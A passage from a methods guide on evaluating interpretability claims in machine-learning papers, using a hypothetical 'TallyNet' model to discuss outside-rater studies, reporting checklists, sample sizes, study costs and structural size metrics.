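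Each anchor should come with examples. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, includes high- and low-scoring examples for every quality in its scoring guide. On an interpretability scale, "active when debt exceeds half of income" is a usable rule, while "responds to risky applicants" gets a 1 because two people would apply it differently. *TN-Eval* (2025) takes a similar approach to judging therapists' notes. A therapist ticks off the required elements that a note covers, and the completeness score is calculated from the ticks rather than assigned directly.

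The scores are still ordinal and lose detail, so the paper should report the number of correct answers beside them. An author who has those numbers may decide that the 1–5 column is unnecessary.

### A version for a small team

A team without the resources to test 340 participants can ask two people from outside the laboratory to use this scale. The team draws eight units at random from each of the five models of each architecture, 80 in total, and shuffles them. Both raters see every unit in the same layout, without knowing which architecture it came from. At five minutes per unit, each rater needs just under seven hours. A third person then applies the rules, or a language model applies them and someone checks a sample of its answers. The team publishes all 160 scores and rules. *Evaluating NLG systems* (2023), a short guide to testing text generators, also recommends archiving individual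 ratings as well as averages.

Suppose both raters give a score of 3 or higher to 28 of 40 units in TallyNet and 16 of 40 in the ordinary network. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a rough interval from 9 to 51. The paper can state that two outside raters, who didn't know which network each unit came from, found working rules for more of TallyNet's units. These results wouldn't show that bank customers understand TallyNet better, that other raters would find the same, or that anyone can follow the whole model. A study of this size would probably miss any difference much smaller than 30 points.

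### What to report

Whichever version a team chooses, the paper or its appendix should give the following:

- the exact claim, the intended audience, and whether people judged a design, a trained model, an explanation or a unit
- the number of trained models of each architecture and their accuracy
- how the team drew the items, and any it left out
- a picture of what each group saw, and how the team hid the source
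- how many people took part, how the team found them, what they knew beforehand, and whether any were authors or acquaintances
- every question and anchor, word for word, and the order of the tasks
- the reason for the sample size, a link to the registered plan, and any departures from it
- the results for every group, including the controls, with intervals and a named agreement statistic for any ratings
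- the individual answers, without names

Much of this overlaps with the form in *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024). The form covers how researchers selected the items, the sample's statistical power, whether the researchers or people they knew took part, and what instructions the evaluators received. Belz and Thomson recommend completing it before the experiment so it can also serve as a registered plan. They wrote it for language-processing systems, so researchers testing a new architecture would need to add details of training runs and matched accuracy.

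The guideline by Rong and colleagues deals more directly with explanations. They recommend a control group without explanations, because a study that only compares different explanations will always rank one highest, even if none of them helps. They also advise measuring what people do as well as what they say. The TallyNet design gives the control group placebic explanations instead of none, which also controls for the effect of having something to read.

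Conclusions also need careful wording. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) examined 220 papers with user studies and found that 88 percent gave no reason for their sample size and 68 percent drew conclusions about people or users in general. "Participants predicted TallyNet's decisions more accurately" is safer than "TallyNet is more interpretable".

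Authors who have only an opinion to report can give readers more information by writing it out than by giving a 4 out of 5. For example, they could write, "We designed this architecture and expect people to find it easier to understand, because each unit uses only two inputs, but nobody outside our team has tested this."

### Is this too much to ask of every paper?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists expense among the main difficulties of studies with people, but payments to laypeople are fairly modest. Paying 340 participants $12 an hour for a half-hour session costs about $2,000 before fees, and Rong and colleagues found that comparable studies with non-experts averaged around 350 people. Building the displays, getting ethical approval and waiting for results may burden a team more than the payments do. Specialists are far more expensive, and for some questions there may not be enough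 of them.

A full study for every paper would therefore be excessive, and it makes more sense to match the evidence to how central the claim is. A paper that presents interpretability as its main contribution should test it with people, while one that mentions it in passing can use the sentence above.

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should define what an explanation is for and how to test it before they invent more methods. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading conferences. According to its answers, 77 percent of the papers proposed new methods, 11 percent formally defined their goals and 11 percent included user studies. In a check of 25 answers, the model agreed with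 the researchers on 88 percent, so the exact shares are uncertain. The share with user studies is much higher than the 0.7 percent that Suh and colleagues found with a keyword search of a far wider range of publications.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about their own projects. About 44 percent said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 76 percent found explanations at least moderately helpful.

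Their checklist requires a precise definition, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. The TallyNet study best meets the requirement for a refutable claim. It doesn't test whether the SHAP bars are faithful, and predicting decisions in an online experiment is only a proxy for what a bank customer would do.

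They discuss the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that anyone could see deep learning's predictions improving, while explainability research has no such clear signal of progress. This reply is persuasive for self-ratings in particular, since an author can raise a self-rating without changing the architecture. They don't call for a pause in developing methods, and they mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, not basic research on how networks work.

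*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post, complains more broadly that position papers in this field are often too vague for authors to know when they have met the demands. The checklist is fairly concrete, but it doesn't specify how many people to test or what to compare against. Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggest replacing repeated user studies with an automated score, once experiments have shown that it predicts how well people do at a particular task. Many papers could then rely on the same experiments, which would reduce the work for each, but somebody has to run those experiments first, and new ones for each new kind of task.

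### Leaving the column out

Authors can also drop the interpretability column and report structural facts, such as the number of rules or active connections in a model. Anyone with the model can check these. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) usefully separates mathematical properties of a model, which don't need a user study, from claims about what a person can predict, which do. For example, each hidden unit in TallyNet uses two inputs by design, but showing that bank customers can follow the model would take a user study.

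Structural numbers, such as unit counts, are most useful for comparing models in the same family. A TallyNet model with 64 units has less for a person to read than one with 640. Even within a family, size is an imperfect guide. *XALIGN* (2026) cites experiments by Lage and colleagues in which model size alone was not the best predictor of how well people performed.

Size counts can give contradictory rankings when the models come from different families. Suppose a TallyNet model has 128 connections into its 64 units, and a decision tree has 1,024 rules, each made up of ten questions. TallyNet looks simpler if the reader compares its connections with the tree's 1,024 rules, but the tree looks simpler if the reader compares them with the ten questions behind any one decision. Both comparisons are accurate, but a connection, a rule and a question are different things to understand. Billa and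 colleagues, who avoided such comparisons, found that the methods that do the most to keep a model small took much longer to train, so training time is worth reporting beside size.

Authors should also state the threshold they use to count connections. If an ordinary network has 900 connections with a strength above 0.01 but only 200 above 0.1, an author could choose whichever number suits the argument. Authors should then delete every connection below the threshold and report the accuracy of the model that remains.
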